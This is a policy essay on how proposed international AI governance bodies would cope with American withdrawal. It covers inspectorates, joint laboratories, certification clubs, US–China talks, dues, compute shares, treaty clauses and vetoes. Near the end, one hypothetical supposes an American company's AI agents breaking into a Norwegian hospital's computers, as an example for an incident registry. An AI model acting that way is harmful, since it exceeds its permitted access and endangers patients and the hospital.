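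A laboratory that lost American support would lose money, researchers and perhaps chips. Other rich governments could replace the money if they wanted to and hire many of the researchers, but they could not quickly replace the chips if the United States restricted exports. A European-led laboratory would face the risk of export restrictions even if the United States had never joined.

### A club that certifies

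A certification club would set standards, check whether members enforce them, and restrict trade with countries or companies that fall short. *Look to the Skies* recommends the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a model, because its rules have kept up with aviation from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves. It points out that AI, like aviation, is already part of daily life, whereas governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start. IPS Journal prefers smaller bodies that governments set up quickly to address one problem, such as the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering in 1989.

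Such a club needs little money, and its power comes from market access. Suppose an American developer makes $10 billion a year in profit at home and $4 billion in the other member countries, and certification costs it $1 billion. If the United States leaves the club, the company can ignore the standards at home, but ignoring them abroad would sacrifice $4 billion to save $1 billion, so it should keep complying there. If the rules also delay every release and bring the total cost to $6 billion, the company would do better to leave those markets or sell them an older model that meets the rules.

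The EU could supply much of the missing market, and its AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell there. But market access only works as leverage if governments are willing to withhold it, and the OECD's 15% minimum corporate tax is a discouraging example. Dozens of countries still apply the tax, so IPS Journal overstates a little in saying the effort unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal. The deal had a backstop that let other countries collect the tax from a multinational whose home country did not. But after Congress threatened to retaliate, the G7 governments agreed in June 2025 to exempt American companies from the backstop.

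The answers in the table are inferences from the record of older organisations, not claims by the people who made the proposals.

| Proposal | Likely strongest backer | What its exit would remove | What others could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | United States | Dues, some staff, and entry to most large AI data centres | Dues and staff, but not entry |
| Joint laboratory | United States, or the EU in a European version | Money, researchers and possibly chips | Most of the money, many researchers, few of the chips |
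| Certification club | United States | A large market and authority over the leading companies | Part of the market, if the EU is willing to use it |
| US–China arrangement | Each equally | The other side of the agreement | Nothing |

### A full budget and 28% of the computers

*Geopolitics of AI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States. About 10% has gone to China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share rose from 60–63% a year in 2022–24 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's data.

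Suppose that every country with AI data centres joins an inspectorate with a budget of $200 million, and that the United States pays 22%, or $44 million. If the United States then leaves, the other members can restore the budget by raising their dues 28%, but the inspectors would be allowed to enter data centres with only 28% of the world's AI computing power. If China leaves too, that share would fall to 18%.

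No increase in dues would let the inspectorate inspect computers in the United States. It would have about three and a half times as much money for each computer it could inspect. Researchers who judged it by budget, staff or number of members would conclude that it had almost completely recovered.

Members could instead pay a fee in proportion to their computing power. The United States would then pay 72% of the budget, and its exit would leave $56 million. This arrangement suits the work better despite the much larger loss, because the agency's workload would fall along with its income. However, some costs, such as a head office and a laboratory for checking chips, would stay the same.

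The 28% is only a rough guide to what inspectors would miss. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, because companies rent many out over the internet. Inspectors in Norway or Malaysia could examine the data centres that American companies run there, but French inspectors would miss a French company that trained its model on rented machines in Virginia.

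Coverage of the most capable systems would probably be lower than 28%, because the largest sites are so concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. An inspectorate that checked only very large sites might find few outside the United States. Companies could also move their riskier work to the United States to avoid inspection.

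Members also care more about covering some countries than others. An inspectorate that lost China but kept the United States would cover about 90% of the computing power, but American officials might still think it worthless if they had joined to see what China was building.

### Washington and Beijing talk

The most ambitious plan for a US–China arrangement is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The two countries would lead a coalition to stop AI capabilities from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and other powerful states could join later. The draft argues that having few parties makes the agreement faster and more flexible.

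The draft also supports the two countries' independent efforts to verify compliance. If one of them left, each would keep its own satellites, intelligence services and analysts, whereas an international inspectorate would lose its right of entry when the treaty ended. But the council would have lost half its founding members, and the remaining country would have little reason to restrain its own companies.

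The United States and China have so far agreed to something much smaller. In September 2026, after President Xi's state visit, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House promised a meeting by November.

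In early November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had been established and the incident channel would follow, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own session in November or the leaders' meeting took its place.

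This arrangement has no treaty and no known budget or secretariat, so a withdrawal could damage almost nothing. Either government could end it by not answering and restart it just as easily, so an interruption might do less lasting harm than it would at an organisation that has to dismiss its staff.

Competition over chips continued throughout. On the day the two leaders met, a new American rule began requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power. In *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, ChinaTalk estimates that China gets about a fifth of its AI computing power by renting it remotely, but doubts whether the US Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

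### Five clauses for a founding treaty

**A cap on any one payer** spreads the cost of an exit without reducing it, because the other members in effect pay for it in advance. On the UN scale, the United States pays 22%, China 20% and everyone else 58%. In a body that used this scale with a cap of 10%, everyone else would pay 80% from the first day, which is 38% more than without the cap. If the United States then left, their combined bill would rise by another 12.5%, compared with 34% under the UN's own ceiling. The experience of UNESCO and the UN also shows that a cap on dues is of limited use if one donor can supply most of the voluntary contributions, so the cap would have to cover those too.

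**Prepaid money** could help more, and the sums are manageable for an inspectorate. The $200 million body above would need a reserve of $176 million to replace missing American dues of $44 million a year for one four-year presidential term. Covering a gap as long as UNESCO's, nearly 12 years, would take $528 million. A permanent endowment that paid out 4% a year would need $1.1 billion to replace the American share, or $5 billion to cover the whole budget. These figures ignore inflation. The money has to arrive early, because Congress has cancelled contributions it had promised but not paid. AI companies could afford to endow such a body, but it would then depend on the firms it inspects.

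A reserve on this scale would not sustain a laboratory at the frontier of AI, where the costs are far larger and keep rising.

**A long notice period** gives members time to rewrite a budget, as at UNESCO in 2025. It would do less for an inspectorate, because a government that has given notice can refuse inspectors, and a year is a long time in AI development. A treaty could require inspections to continue until the exit takes effect, but the notice period would protect only the funding unless members could also penalise a government that stopped them, for example by restricting chip sales or market access.

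**A committed host** matters mainly for bodies with buildings and machines. The informatics bureau in Rome closed despite its host, and ITER survived for years before it had a site. For an AI body, the host's commitment matters less than what else the host controls. A laboratory in the United States would have easy access to chips and staff but would give its most powerful member another way to stop its work. A laboratory in Europe could still lose American software and banking services, as officials of the International Criminal Court have.

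The clause allowing **entry into force without a named state** has the clearest precedents. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and several others have not, so it is not in force, though a preparatory commission runs its monitoring stations. The IAEA's founding statute needed 18 ratifications, including those of any three of five named powers, so no single government could block it.

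The Kyoto Protocol on climate change did not name the countries that had to ratify it before it could take effect. It required ratification by countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions, and it took effect in 2005 without the United States, which had produced about 36%. The same formula would not work for AI, because the United States alone could block a treaty that needed countries with 55% of the world's AI computing power, or any share above 28%. The IAEA's rule is a better model for founders who want to start whether or not the United States joins.

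### A veto or a right to leave

Daßler and colleagues model exit clauses as an alternative to vetoes for protecting members who expect to be outvoted. Suppose a standards body is worth 10 to the United States, which the others can outvote, and 30 to everyone else. With a veto, the United States keeps its 10. If it can only leave, the others can pass rules that transfer almost all of the 10 to themselves without making it worthwhile for the United States to leave. The United States would therefore prefer a veto, while the others would prefer to offer it an exit clause.

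Founders seem more likely to include an exit clause when members can be outvoted. Among 264 organisations created since the 1940s, 41% of those that decide unanimously have an exit clause, compared with 57% of those that use majority votes and 77% of those that use weighted votes.

An agreement to slow down AI adds what Daßler and colleagues call a commitment problem, because a state can gain by leaving while the others keep to the limits. If membership is worth 10 to the United States but racing ahead alone is worth 15, it will leave even if it can veto decisions it dislikes. Keeping it in would also require a penalty for leaving worth at least 5, perhaps in lost sales to the remaining members. The others would soon drop their own limits, so the payoff of 15 might not last, but a government in a hurry could still be tempted to leave.

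A veto can stop an organisation from working, as the blockade of the WTO's appeals court showed. Even milder government control slows the work. The UN climate panel takes six or seven years over each cycle of reports and the biodiversity panel about three, Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations. Governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. An AI body on that schedule would describe models that companies had long since replaced.

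One compromise would be to limit what a veto covers. The American veto at the International Monetary Fund covers major changes but not everyday decisions. An AI agency could likewise let a large member block new obligations for itself, while a simple majority appointed inspectors, passed the budget and published findings. This might satisfy a government that fears foreign rules, but it would not satisfy one that objects to inspection itself.

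### Starting without the United States

Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. A UN agency for AI may therefore have to start without American support. In one respect this is safer than losing that support later, because the agency's budget would never have depended on American money.

The case for a smaller coalition starts from the group argument that a few members can sustain an organisation if they gain more than it costs. European countries, Japan, South Korea and Canada could easily pay for standards, testing research and an incident registry. Some potential members also control parts of the supply chain that American companies need. Almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), and one Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A coalition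 that included these places but not China would have at most 18% of the world's AI computing power, though more leverage than that share suggests.

Using that leverage would be difficult because Taiwan, Japan and most of Europe rely on the United States for their security. Rich governments quickly gave way on the minimum tax under a much weaker threat. The EU, the natural leader of such a coalition, may not see the need for one. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems.

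Whether the coalition would be idle depends on the job its founders gave it. An inspectorate could be fully staffed but have no right to enter the data centres that prompted its creation, which would make it a zombie from the start. A registry would do better, because victims, not only developers, can report incidents. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Norwegian hospital's computers, the hospital could tell the registry what had happened, though not why. A standards body would fall between the two, since American companies might follow its standards to sell abroad.

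A registry or a set of common tests would also be easier for the United States to join later. American officials object to international authority over AI, and they could share incident reports without accepting any. An inspectorate could offer a smaller budget or better management, as UNIDO did, but that would not address their objection.
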